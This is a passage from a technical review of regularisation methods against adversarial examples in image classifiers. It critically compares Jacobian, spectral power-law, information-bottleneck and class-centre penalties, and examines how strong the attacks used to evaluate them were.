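With g = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and ε = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If ε instead limits the ℓ2 length of the perturbation, the best attack points along g, and the loss rises by ε times the length of g, or about 0.055.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) shows that training on the average of the clean loss and the FGSM loss is, to first order, ordinary training plus a penalty. The penalty is ε/2 times the sum of the absolute derivatives of the loss with respect to the inputs. Training on attacked inputs alone raises the weight to ε. For linear classifiers with the logistic loss, *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) gives a tighter connection, bounding the adversarial objective above and below using a penalty on the weights.

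Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also prove that at the start of training, the sum of absolute derivatives grows with the square root of the number of inputs, for almost any architecture. A 224-by-224-pixel image has 49 times as many inputs as a 32-by-32 one, so an untrained network for the larger image should be about seven times as vulnerable to the same change per pixel. In their experiments, the dependence on image size persisted after training but weakened under stronger regularisation.

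The approximation can fail at larger ε because the gradient itself changes as the input moves. Suppose the loss along the direction of attack rises by 0.1ε + 10ε², where the second term comes from curvature. At ε = 0.001, the gradient contributes 0.0001 and the curvature 0.00001. At ε = 0.1, they contribute 0.01 and 0.1. A penalty that reduced the gradient at the clean input to zero would therefore remove about 91% of the increase at the smaller ε but only about 9% at the larger one. FGSM would then have no gradient to follow, but PGD could find a rising direction after one random step. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues accept that curvature could dominate for finite perturbations. Their experiments suggest that it usually did not dominate, and a gradient penalty also gave some protection against iterative attacks.

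The loss gradient shrinks when a network is confident. This can mask gradients from an attack, but it also leaves a penalty on the loss gradient with little effect, even if the scores change steeply. For this reason, *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) penalises the gradient of each output instead.

### Penalties on the Jacobian

The most common Jacobian penalty is the squared Frobenius norm, averaged over the training inputs:

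$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{task}}+\beta\;\mathbb{E}_x\|J(x)\|_F^2 .$$

J is usually the Jacobian of the network's scores before they are converted into probabilities. The penalty would be 2β for network A above and 901β for network B. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (Jakubovitz and Giryes, 2018) justifies this kind of penalty with a first-order lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The bound is the gap between the top two scores divided by √2‖J‖_F, so a gap of 5 and a norm of 2 give a bound of about 1.8.

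The networks were trained normally, then trained further with the penalty, and tested with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the decision boundary as flat and steps toward it. On MNIST, the average successful perturbation grew from 21% to 34% of the length of the input vector, while clean accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.4%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, it grew from 1.2% to 3.4%, and clean accuracy rose slightly from 88.8% to 89.2%. DeepFool doesn't always find the shortest successful perturbation, so these figures may overstate how large a perturbation needs to be.

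Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, used random projections of the output to estimate the penalty with little compute. On MNIST, the penalty reduced the average Jacobian norm from 32.9 to 1.1, while ordinary weight decay reduced it to 4.6. Clean accuracy was 99.0% with the penalty and 98.9% without it. Their penalised network also withstood PGD better than a network trained on FGSM examples, but the comparison favoured their network because the FGSM examples had perturbations of at most 0.01, while the PGD test allowed about 0.125.

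These penalties act only at the training inputs, whereas the bound of Yang and colleagues depends on the largest Jacobian norm anywhere nearby. Jakubovitz and Giryes measured the average norm on MNIST at clean inputs and at the DeepFool examples made from them:

| Training | Clean inputs | DeepFool examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.188 |
| Adversarial training | 0.141 | 0.143 |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.032 | 0.055 |

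The Jacobian penalty produced the lowest norm at both kinds of input, but the norm rose by about 75% between them, whereas it hardly changed under adversarial training. This difference may arise partly because DeepFool had to move inputs further to fool the penalised network. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues similarly found that gradient norms differed strikingly between training and test images.

The choice of norm also matters. The Frobenius norm suits attacks limited in ℓ2, which Jakubovitz and Giryes suspect is why their MNIST network did worse against an attack that changes only a few pixels. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) instead penalises the largest ℓ2 norm among the individual outputs' gradients, and reports better clean and robust accuracy on two harder image datasets.

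Jakubovitz and Giryes generally got less robustness when they penalised the Jacobian of a layer one or two before the output instead of the output's Jacobian, even though the hidden-layer version seems closer to a spectral penalty. A plausible reason is that a hidden layer may respond strongly in directions that barely affect later layers, so penalising its Jacobian partly reduces sensitivity that is harmless.

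*Adversarial Robustness via Stochastic Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity* (Fidel, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) penalises the sensitivity of hidden units more directly. The method adds random noise of a fixed length to each training input, measures how far every unit's activation moves, and penalises that movement along with the output Jacobian. However, as with the linear unit of Goodfellow and colleagues, a layer can move little under random noise and still be vulnerable to attack. Fidel and colleagues also aim to flatten the loss gradients so that attacks have trouble finding adversarial examples, which would be gradient masking. They rely on the Jacobian term to move the decision boundary itself. They report that networks trained with both penalties withstood gradient-based attacks and attacks that search along the decision boundary.

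### A penalty on each layer's largest singular value

Yang and colleagues avoid computing the Jacobian by using the limit that the weight matrices place on its norm. For the last hidden layer of a network with L layers, and slopes of at most 1, this limit is

$$\|J(x)\|_2\;\le\;\prod_{l=1}^{L-1}\sigma_{\max}(W^{l}),$$

where σ_max is the largest singular value. They replace the product with a sum that is easier to differentiate, and penalise

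$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\sigma_{\max}^2(W^{l}) .$$

For the two networks above, the penalty is 0.5β for A and 450β for B. The limit on the Jacobian holds at every possible input, whereas a penalty measured at training inputs doesn't guarantee a limit elsewhere. However, the limit can be very loose. If one layer multiplies its two inputs by 2 and 0.5 and the next multiplies them by 0.5 and 2, the product of the layers' largest singular values is 4, but the two layers together leave every input unchanged. Penalties on layer-by-layer Jacobians have the same problem, and Hoffman and colleagues cite earlier reports that these penalties reduced clean accuracy for little gain in robustness. *DREG* (2026) also works layer by layer, but weights each unit's penalty by the slope of its non-linear function at the current input, so that inactive units count for less.

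Yang and colleagues leave the output layer out of their sum because they want hidden layers that stay robust when someone later trains a new output layer on top. The network can therefore partly get around the constraint by shrinking its hidden weights and enlarging its output weights to compensate. In a toy problem with four data points, the output weights grew, but the decision boundary still moved away from the data.

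They measured adversarial distances with the Tangent Attack, which uses only the network's answers and searches for the nearest point with a different label:

- On MNIST, the penalty increased the average distance at a small cost in clean accuracy, and did better on both counts than a version that included the output layer.
- On CIFAR-10, both versions improved accuracy and distance by similar amounts. Most of the gain came from images that had been close to the boundary.
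- When the network learned its hidden layers without labels, the average gain was small.
- When they trained on ImageNet and then adapted the network to CIFAR-10, every variant reached about 96% accuracy, but the distances differed widely. The best result came from using the penalty only in the first stage, and adding it during adaptation typically reduced robustness.

The ImageNet result is the most useful of these because it shows that networks with the same clean accuracy can differ greatly in sensitivity. The Tangent Attack doesn't use gradients, so masked gradients can't explain the gains. But the attack is a single heuristic search that may miss closer adversarial examples, and the experiments don't include an adversarially trained network for comparison.

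### Jacobian penalties as a surrogate for the attacked loss

Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, prove two results about how far a Jacobian penalty can stand in for adversarial training. They begin with the first-order estimate of the loss under attack, and assume that the loss can't change faster than a fixed multiple of the change in the scores. For cross-entropy and ℓ∞ attacks that multiple is 1, which gives

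$$L(x)+\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|\;\le\;L(x)+\varepsilon\sum_{k,i}|J_{ki}(x)| .$$

For ℓ2 attacks, a similar bound uses the squared Frobenius norm. Minimising the right-hand side therefore limits the estimate of the attacked loss on the left. The true attacked loss can exceed both sides, because the estimate ignores curvature.

The bound is loose in practice. In Wu and Li's MNIST experiment without a penalty, the absolute entries of the Jacobian summed to 2,289, so at ε = 0.03 the bound allows the loss to rise by about 69. Uniform guessing among ten digits gives a loss of only 2.3. Wu and Li acknowledge that the full penalty may be too strong and multiply it by an adjustable factor. The weight should be 0.03 in theory, but they used 0.001 and 0.005 in their experiments, and at those weights the penalised loss is no longer guaranteed to exceed the estimate. They observed, however, that it stayed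 above the loss under PGD throughout a training run.

Their other result limits how much the penalised loss can differ between training data and new data. It assumes bounded inputs and weights, a bounded loss, and ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) that are never exactly at zero. The limit shrinks as the Jacobian norm falls and as the number of training examples grows, but increases with the square root of the number of weights. The result identifies the Jacobian norm as a relevant quantity, but for their network, with roughly 109,000 weights and 1,000 training images, the limit exceeds 10,000 and so guarantees nothing.

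The measured results were much better than the theory requires. Under a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 0.03 in the ℓ∞ norm, the larger penalty raised robust accuracy from 70.3% to 88.7% and clean accuracy from 89.5% to 92.8%. However, ε = 0.03 is a small perturbation for MNIST. Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 on the same digits, and a first-order approximation is much less reliable at that size.

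## Experiments with the power-law target

Nassar and colleagues tested their penalty on MNIST, always with a target exponent of 1. They chose MNIST because large networks can learn it at a very low learning rate and without other regularisation, so that they could attribute changes in robustness to the spectrum. They trained each network from three random starting points and attacked it with FGSM and with 40 steps of PGD. They tried three weights for the penalty (β = 1, 2 and 5) and presented the best. They report accuracy only as curves against ε, so readers can tell which networks were more robust but not easily by how much.

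### One hidden layer of 2,000 units

The simplest network had one hidden layer of 2,000 sigmoid units with batch normalisation. Under the penalty, the layer's spectrum followed 1/n closely, and the network withstood both attacks much better than the same network trained without the penalty. Batch normalisation helped the spectrum reach its target sooner but made no difference to the robustness of the unpenalised network. Nassar and colleagues concede that other defences achieve far more, but emphasise that they got this robustness without training on adversarial examples.

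The penalty flattened the spectrum, so the penalised layer needed many more directions than the unpenalised layer to account for 90% of its variance. Stringer and colleagues argue that a flatter spectrum should make a code less robust. Their theorem concerns only the tail of an infinitely long spectrum, so this result doesn't contradict it. But it is hard to credit the gain in robustness to the mechanism that motivated the penalty, because the unpenalised network's spectrum didn't fall too slowly overall.

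The unpenalised network may also have been too weak a baseline. In the reviews published by NeurIPS, one of the paper's four reviewers suggested that it would be stronger if training started at a learning rate of 0.1 or 0.01. Nassar and colleagues had used 0.0001 for every network because their method of estimating eigenvalues is accurate only when the weights change slowly.

### Whitened and penalised layers in deeper networks

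Because the theorem does not specify what spectra the intermediate layers should have, Nassar and colleagues tested whether those spectra affect robustness. They used a dense network (every unit connects to every unit in the next layer) with three hidden layers of 1,000 units. They whitened the second hidden layer, which made its spectrum flat, and applied the power-law penalty to the third.

Whitening alone made the network less robust. Adding the penalty gave the last hidden layer's spectrum a 1/n tail but did not restore the lost robustness. A network can therefore have the target spectrum in its last hidden layer and still be less robust than an ordinary network.

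Nassar and colleagues attribute the damage to the flat spectrum of the middle layer. But whitening also changes how sensitive the network is, because it divides the activations along each direction by their standard deviation. A direction with a variance of 0.0001 is stretched by a factor of 100, and so is any change that an attacker can make along it. Because whitening both flattens the spectrum and amplifies small changes, the experiment doesn't show which one caused the damage. Amplification would also explain why the repair failed, since a penalty on the last layer's covariance doesn't require the network to undo the amplification.

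They then left out the whitening and compared penalizing only the last hidden layer with penalizing all hidden layers, in both the dense network and a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. The convolutional network had two layers of filters, with 16 and 32 channels, followed by a layer of 1,000 units.

| Layers penalised | Dense network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
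| Last hidden layer only | No gain in robustness | More robust |
| All hidden layers | More robust | More robust, by about as much as with the last layer only |

Even when the penalty covered every layer, only the last one settled at the 1/n target. The earlier layers moved closer to it. Nassar and colleagues suggest starting with a steeper target in the first layer and lowering the exponent to 1 by the last, but they did not try this.

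They also trained both networks with what they call Jacobian regularisation, a penalty on the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Under attack, this older penalty did better than the spectral one in both networks. Under random noise the gap was smaller, and the spectral penalty did better among the convolutional networks.

### How strong the attacks were

The PGD attack in these experiments may be weaker than a standard 40-step attack. In Nassar and colleagues' formula, each step moves the input by 0.01 times the gradient, whereas the usual ℓ∞ attack uses the gradient's sign. Forty sign steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by 0.4, but with the raw gradient, a pixel whose derivative averages 0.05 moves by only 40 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.02, however large ε is. If their code follows the formula, any penalty that shrinks the loss gradient also weakens the attack, even if the penalty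 doesn't move the decision boundary away from the data.

This matters most for the Jacobian penalty, which shrinks that gradient. One reviewer of the paper by Nassar and colleagues noticed that accuracy under this penalty stayed high and never reached zero, and asked for confirmation that a large enough perturbation would reduce it to zero. The reviewer also suggested plotting FGSM and PGD on the same axes to check that PGD lowers accuracy more at every ε. FGSM doesn't have this problem unless the gradient vanishes altogether, but it is a weak test on its own.

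The same reviewer did not think gradient masking explained the gains from the spectral penalty, because accuracy fell to zero as ε grew and the network's sensitivity maps looked sensible. A sensitivity map shows how strongly each pixel of an image affects one eigenvalue of the last hidden layer. But the maps are a poor guide to robustness. When Nassar and colleagues penalised only the last layer of the dense network, its maps improved without any gain in robustness.

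The reviewers' main objection was that every experiment used MNIST. One pointed out that natural images have a very different spectrum from MNIST images, and that Stringer and colleagues had tied the exponent to the dimension of the images. Another asked whether exponents above 1 might work better. The penalty already had an extra term to discourage slow decay, and the networks trained with the Jacobian penalty had spectra that fell much faster than 1/n.

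### Varying the exponent

Gerum and colleagues answered that question with their simpler penalty on the fitted slope. They modelled their networks on those of Nassar and colleagues but used tanh units (smooth units with outputs between −1 and 1), and they added a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They ran each network with a weak penalty (β = 0.1) and a strong one (β = 1). They report attacks on each network at a value of ε that roughly halved its accuracy.

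| Network and data | ε | Best exponent for clean accuracy | Best exponent under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, MNIST | 0.05 | About 3 | Robustness rose with the exponent |
| Three hidden layers, MNIST | 0.05 | About 2.4 | About 2.1 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.1 | Lower exponents generally better | No clear peak |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | Below 1 | About 3 |

The sentence describing the CIFAR-10 results mistakenly refers to MNIST, but the accompanying figure and the abstract give the correct dataset. The abstract also overstates the MNIST results by claiming that low exponents gave the convolutional network its best robustness.

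In the shallow network, clean accuracy stayed between 93% and 95% across exponents, so a steeper spectrum improved robustness with almost no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, however, clean accuracy was best with exponents below 1 and robustness with exponents around 3.

The shallow network also provides a control. When the target matched the exponent that the network reached without a penalty, the weakly penalised network was exactly as robust as the unpenalised one, so adding a penalty was not enough to improve robustness. Robustness changed when the exponent changed, which is better evidence that the spectrum affects robustness than a single comparison between a penalised and an unpenalised network.

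Gerum and colleagues got more robustness by concentrating the variance in fewer directions, whereas in the shallow network of Nassar and colleagues, robustness rose when the penalty spread the variance over more. At least one of these gains must therefore depend on something other than the steepness of the spectrum. The two networks differ in their units, use of batch normalisation and form of penalty, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

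Like Nassar and colleagues, Gerum and colleagues write PGD with steps proportional to the gradient. At ε = 0.05, a pixel reaches the permitted limit within 40 steps only if its derivative averages at least 0.125. This makes little difference to the conclusion for the dense networks, because similar exponents worked best against FGSM. It casts more doubt on the result for the convolutional network trained on MNIST, where the strong penalty helped against PGD but not against FGSM, because smaller gradients alone could produce that pattern.

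The perturbations were also small. Those used on the dense networks were 0.05, one-sixth the size of those Mądry and colleagues used on the same digits. Gerum and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small networks, and that larger ones or other architectures might favour different exponents.

### A null result on CIFAR-10

Holzhausen, Merlid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Biologically Inspired Mechanisms of Adversarial Robustness*, applied the penalty of Nassar and colleagues to CIFAR-10, again with a target exponent of 1, and found no gain in robustness. They compared five networks, each with one hidden layer:

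- an ordinary network;
- one with weight decay;
- one with a penalty on the hidden layer's Jacobian;
- one with the power-law penalty;
- one whose hidden layer learned without labels, by a rule due to Krotov and Hopfield. For each image, the most active unit shifts its weights toward the image, and a lower-ranked unit shifts its weights away.

The experiments tested each network against FGSM, a 10-step PGD attack, and random perturbations of fixed length. The PGD attack moves every pixel by ε/10 at each step, so it can reach the permitted limit whatever the size of the gradient. Krotov and Hopfield's rule gave the most robust network in all three tests, followed by weight decay and then the Jacobian penalty. The power-law network did about as badly as the ordinary one under FGSM and PGD, and clearly worse under random perturbations.

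Holzhausen and colleagues tested each network only on the images it had classified correctly before the attack. This favours less accurate networks, because the images they get right tend to be the easy ones. The network trained with Krotov and Hopfield's rule was the least accurate, so it may have benefited. The power-law network was also less accurate than the ordinary one and should have benefited too, so its lack of any advantage is stronger evidence against the power-law target.

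The null result may be due to training batches that were too small. Nassar and colleagues say that a batch must contain at least as many inputs as the widest layer has units, and they used 1.5 times as many. A reviewer of their paper found batches of 1,500 to 3,500 images for the dense networks and 6,000 for the convolutional ones in their code. Holzhausen and colleagues used batches of 1,000. They don't state the width of their hidden layer, but they discuss its spectrum beyond the 800th eigenvalue, so it must have more than 800 units. Matching the 1.5 ratio would therefore have required more than 1,200 images per batch. If the layer had more than 1,000 units, their batches were also below the minimum that Nassar and colleagues give.

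Small batches distort eigenvalue estimates considerably. If 800 independent units all have variance 1, the true spectrum is flat, but random-matrix theory predicts that eigenvalues computed from 1,000 inputs will range from about 0.01 to 3.6. A penalty on such estimates would train the layer to correct a slope caused by sampling error.

But batch size probably doesn't explain the result. After training, Holzhausen and colleagues found that the penalised layer's spectrum fit a power law well on CIFAR-10 images, although its exponent was further from 1 than they had expected. The penalty had largely produced the intended spectrum, but the network had not become robust.

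Other differences make this an imperfect replication. The code contains a modified version of the original penalty, according to the project description on Ecosyste.ms (*BioInspiredRobustness*). Holzhausen and colleagues also define the spectrum on the inputs to the non-linear function, whereas Nassar and colleagues use its outputs. A dense network is also a poor choice for CIFAR-10, and Gerum and colleagues left such networks out of their own CIFAR-10 experiments because the accuracy was too low. *Exploring mechanisms of Neural Robustness* (Holzhausen, Merlid and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reported the same result from the same experiment.

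The penalty reduced the hidden layer's Jacobian norm compared with the ordinary network, but by less than weight decay or the Jacobian penalty did. Holzhausen and colleagues suggest that this didn't help because the norm changed abruptly from place to place, which they take as a sign of a strongly folded surface. They base this on one random plane through a single image, so the folding remains a hypothesis.

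Their test with pure noise as the input is more informative. The penalised layer had a power-law spectrum on images but a completely flat one on noise, whereas the layer trained with Krotov and Hopfield's rule had a power law on both. The penalty had shaped the network's response to the kind of variation in its training images, but an attacker can use other kinds.

A power law also does not prove that a network has learned anything useful. The same hidden layer had an apparent power law on CIFAR-10 images before training, when its weights were still random.

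### Spectra of networks trained without a spectral penalty

Other researchers have looked for the same connection by measuring spectra after training, without imposing a target spectrum. According to Gerum and colleagues, Kong and colleagues found that networks more resistant to adversarial attacks had spectra closer to those of the visual cortex. This correlation is equally compatible with the spectrum shaping robustness and with robustness shaping the spectrum.

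Ghosh and colleagues found that exponents near 1 were associated with good performance, and networks with such exponents also coped better when some labels were wrong during fine-tuning (further training on a new task). This is a different kind of robustness from resistance to adversarial examples. Wrong labels corrupt what a network learns from, while adversarial examples exploit a network that has finished learning, so a network could handle wrong labels well and still do badly on adversarial examples.

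Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, set a target for the distances between activation vectors and then examined the spectrum that resulted. They penalise

$$\left|\frac{d_{\text{between}}}{d_{\text{within}}}-r\right| ,$$

where the two distances are the average squared distances between the activation vectors of inputs from different classes and from the same class, and r is a target slightly above 1. If the average is 24 between classes and 20 within them, the ratio is 1.2, and a target of 1.1 gives a penalty of 0.1.

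Ren and colleagues trained one layer at a time, with the earlier layers frozen. They used an ordinary classification loss, computed through a random output layer that they later discarded, to keep the activations useful for the task. With three hidden layers of 1,000 units, their networks reached about the same clean accuracy as ordinarily trained networks on MNIST and on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10. Their networks also lost accuracy more slowly under FGSM and random noise, especially when classifying from the deeper layers.

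All three hidden layers had a broken power law, like the one that Pospisil and Pillow found in mice. The tail fell more slowly in the ordinarily trained network, and Ren and colleagues attribute that network's fragility to this slower decay. But their method also differs from ordinary training in using class distances and training each layer separately, and either difference could produce both the robustness and the steep tail. FGSM may also have missed adversarial examples that an iterative attack would find.

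The association between robustness and a steep spectrum appears elsewhere too. Holzhausen and colleagues found that weight decay and the Jacobian penalty both produced steeper spectra than ordinary training did. Of the two, weight decay produced the steeper spectrum and the more robust network. Neither spectrum was close to a power law.

A steep spectrum may be a by-product of low sensitivity. Suppose a linear layer receives two independent inputs with variances 1 and 0.01, and multiplies them by 1 and 5 respectively. Its spectrum is (1, 0.25), and it can stretch a small change fivefold. If training reduces the second weight from 5 to 1, the greatest stretch falls to 1 and the spectrum becomes (1, 0.01). The smaller weight causes both the greater robustness and the steeper spectrum.

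### Necessity, sufficiency and cause

A 1/n spectrum is not necessary for robustness. The networks that Nassar and colleagues trained with the Jacobian penalty were more robust than their spectrally penalised ones but, as they point out, did not have a 1/n spectrum. Weak attacks could have exaggerated that result. This problem does not affect the CIFAR-10 comparison, in which the weight-decay network lacked a power law and still outperformed the power-law network under a PGD attack with full-sized steps.

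The 1/n spectrum also isn't sufficient for robustness. One reviewer of Nassar and colleagues had already read their results as showing that the spectrum was "neither necessary nor sufficient". A defender of the 1/n hypothesis could object that the fragile dense networks had the right spectrum only in their last layer, and that no experiment has achieved it in every layer of a deep network. This objection doesn't apply to the CIFAR-10 network of Holzhausen and colleagues, which has only one hidden layer, though that layer's exponent may not have been close enough to 1.

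It is harder to settle whether the spectrum can cause robustness. The exponent sweep by Gerum and colleagues is the best evidence that it can, because they changed the target and robustness changed with it. However, their dense networks became more robust when the exponent moved toward 2 to 3, so the sweep doesn't single out 1/n as the cause. It also doesn't show how the effect arises. Training must change the weights to reach a new exponent, which can also alter the Jacobian and the distance to the decision boundary, and Gerum and colleagues measured neither. Separating these from the spectrum would require networks with different exponents but equal Jacobian norms and equal distances between their activations and the boundary. If robustness still varied with the exponent, the spectrum would have an effect of its own.

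## Information limits, class centres and brain recordings as targets

Because a covariance spectrum doesn't depend on which input produced which activations, a network can match the target and still respond badly to individual inputs. Other penalties constrain the link between inputs and activations more closely. One group limits how much a layer retains about its input. Another assigns each class a fixed point, or copies the similarities between images that researchers have measured in an animal's brain. Most of these penalties looked promising in their first tests, but stronger attacks or better controls later weakened the case for them.

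### The variational information bottleneck

An image contains far more detail than a classifier needs to name its class. The information bottleneck is a training objective that favours layers that keep what predicts the label and discard the rest. Let X be the input, Y the label and Z the layer's activations, and let I be mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The objective is to minimise

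$$-I(Z,Y)+\beta\, I(Z,X).$$

If attacks work by altering details irrelevant to the label, a layer that discards those details should be harder to fool.

Mutual information is hard to compute in a deep network. Alemi and colleagues therefore replaced it with a bound, in a method called the variational information bottleneck (VIB). Each unit k outputs a mean μₖ(x) and a standard deviation σₖ(x), and the network draws its activation at random from the normal distribution with those values. The target is a fixed Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every unit. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, between each input's distribution and this target:

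$$R=\frac{\beta}{2}\;\mathbb{E}_x\sum_k\big(\mu_k(x)^2+\sigma_k(x)^2-1-\ln\sigma_k(x)^2\big).$$

A unit with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 contributes ½(4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39) = 2.32 before multiplying by β, and a unit with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 contributes nothing. The average divergence is an upper limit on the information the layer carries about the input. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes ln 10, or about 2.30, in the same units.

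A useful network cannot reach this target. If the penalty fell to zero, every input would produce the same distribution of activations, and the later layers would have no information about the label. The weight β therefore sets how far from the target training stops. A power-law spectrum differs in that a network can match it exactly and still classify well.

Limiting the information in a layer also doesn't limit its sensitivity to small input changes. Neurons that all switch on above the same brightness together carry at most one bit, but a tiny change in brightness at the threshold still flips that bit. The penalty limits how many distinctions a layer makes but doesn't control which inputs it separates.

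A variant called the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) replaces the single Gaussian with one Gaussian per class, centred on a point μ_y that the network learns. Because CEB fixes the variances at 1, the divergence reduces to half the squared distance between an input's mean activation vector and the point for its class. Fischer and Alemi reported that CEB networks could withstand PGD better than adversarially trained ones without loss of clean accuracy.

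### Stronger attacks on bottleneck networks

Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) retested both methods in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*. They first repeated the original VIB experiment on MNIST with a 256-unit bottleneck layer. Under FGSM, the VIB networks kept much more of their accuracy than an ordinary network did.

However, some VIB networks did better at ε = 0.5 than any classifier should. With pixel values between 0 and 1, this ε allows an attacker to turn every image the same shade of grey, so accuracy should be no higher than the 10% expected from guessing. FGSM must therefore have missed some adversarial examples. Korshunova and colleagues then attacked the networks with 40 steps of PGD at ε = 0.2, increasing the number of random starting points. With enough of them, robust accuracy fell to zero.

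Korshunova and colleagues tested CEB on CIFAR-10. Under a 20-step PGD attack from a single starting point, some undefended networks were more accurate than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which had a reported robust accuracy of 45.8%. This result mainly reflects the weakness of the attack. Korshunova and colleagues then combined the two PGD variants from AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, which tries each wrong class in turn. This stronger attack reduced the undefended networks' accuracy to zero. The CEB networks' accuracy under it varied widely between random seeds, and the best kept 15.8%, although clean accuracy was above 90%.

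They plotted that best network's loss around a test image and found it unusually flat, which explains why attacks that follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss had done poorly. Some of the remaining 15.8% may also be due to failed attacks. They call their evidence "inconclusive" on whether information bottlenecks make a network any more robust than an undefended one.

Korshunova and colleagues also built a toy problem to test whether VIB picks the right features. Each input has two numbers. The sign of the first always gives the correct label, and its size ranges up to 10. The sign of the second gives the correct label 90% of the time, and its size never exceeds 1. A network needs only one bit, the sign of the first number, which is also harder for an attacker to flip. The VIB classifier relied on both numbers, so an attacker could cause errors by shifting the second by 1. They could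 not say whether the optimiser, the approximate bound or the competing terms in the loss were responsible.

A more general explanation comes from work they cite by Cemgil and colleagues, who attributed the fragility of a related generative model to an objective that doesn't control how the network encodes inputs outside the data distribution. The power-law penalty has the same weakness. Holzhausen and colleagues found that their penalised layer had the intended spectrum on images but not on noise.

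### The HSIC bottleneck

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, avoid random activations and measure dependence directly. They use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which compares two sets of similarities. For a batch of n inputs, the matrix K_X holds the similarity between each pair of inputs, and K_Z holds the similarity between the corresponding activation vectors. A function called a kernel computes each similarity. The estimate is

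$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K_XHK_ZH),$$

where H subtracts the averages from the matrices. HSIC is large when inputs that resemble each other also have similar activations, and with a suitable kernel it also detects non-linear dependence.

Take the four inputs (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 1), with a label equal to the first number, and use the inner product as the kernel. If a layer copies both numbers, its HSIC is 32/9 = 3.56 with the input and 16/9 = 1.78 with the label. If the layer drops the second number, its HSIC with the input falls to 1.78, while its HSIC with the label stays the same. Wang and colleagues want the network to make this kind of change, so they train on

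$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{task}}+\sum_{l}\Big[\beta_x\,\mathrm{HSIC}(h^{l},X)-\beta_y\,\mathrm{HSIC}(h^{l},Y)\Big],$$

where the sum runs over the layers, and β_x and β_y are the weights of the input term and the label term. Neither measure has a numerical target. The loss pushes dependence on the input down and dependence on the label up, and training settles on a compromise.

Their main experiment without adversarial training used ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The attack was 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

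| Training loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 95.32% | 8.57% |
| Task loss and input term | 10.03% | 10.10% |
| Task loss and label term | 95.50% | 1.90% |
| Task loss and both terms | 95.35% | 34.85% |

With the input term alone, the last hidden layer stopped depending on the input, and accuracy fell to chance. Adding both terms quadrupled robust accuracy without reducing accuracy on clean images. On MNIST, the same method reached only 8.33% accuracy at ε = 0.3, which is below chance.

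The CIFAR-10 gain is hard to interpret, partly because the attack probably missed some adversarial examples. An ordinary network kept 8.57% accuracy under this attack, whereas the stronger attacks of Korshunova and colleagues reduced similar undefended networks to 0% with the same kind of perturbation.

The HSIC values in the last hidden layer also do not track robustness. The ordinary network had an HSIC of 3.45 with the input, compared with 6.07 for the robust network, so by this measure the robust network retained more information about its input. Wang and colleagues explain that dependence on the label matters too, and it was higher in the robust network (8.30 against 4.76). But raising β_x from 0.006 to 0.008 only lowered the robust network's HSIC with the input from 6.07 to 4.44 and with the label from 8.30 to 8.21, while robust accuracy fell from 34.85% to 8.43%. Such a small change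 should not have removed the whole gain if low dependence on the input and high dependence on the label were enough for robustness.

Wang and colleagues also state a theorem that, for normally distributed inputs, a low HSIC(X, Z) limits how far a small perturbation can move the output on average. They acknowledge that real inputs may not be normally distributed. The proof also has a gap, because it limits the size of the output's average derivative but treats this as a limit on the derivative's average size. For example, if x is normally distributed with variance 1, sin(100x) has an average derivative of almost exactly zero because its positive and negative slopes cancel, yet its slope reaches 100.

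Wang and colleagues tested the HSIC bottleneck with AutoAttack at a range of perturbation sizes and found it more robust overall than VIB and two other penalties of this family. They describe the gain without adversarial training as modest. Korshunova and colleagues tested VIB and CEB but not HSIC, so their results are a reason for caution about the HSIC bottleneck but don't refute it. When Wang and colleagues added the penalty to PGD-based adversarial training on the same network, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 43.42% to 44.46%.

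The later *IB-RAR* (2023) applies an information-bottleneck penalty to layers selected for their robustness. It reports gains over ordinary training and other bottleneck methods, and also when combined with adversarial training.

### Fixed centres for each class

CEB pulls activations toward class points that the network learns. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, fix the points before training instead. Their Max-Mahalanobis centre loss is

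$$L=\tfrac12\,\|h(x)-\mu_y\|_2^2,$$

where h(x) is the activation vector in the last hidden layer and μ_y is the centre for the correct class. At test time, the network assigns an input to the class with the nearest centre. The loss replaces cross-entropy entirely, so there is no separate task loss and no β.

All the centres have the same length C, and Pang and colleagues place them so that the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. For three classes, a layer with two units and C = 10, the centres form an equilateral triangle:

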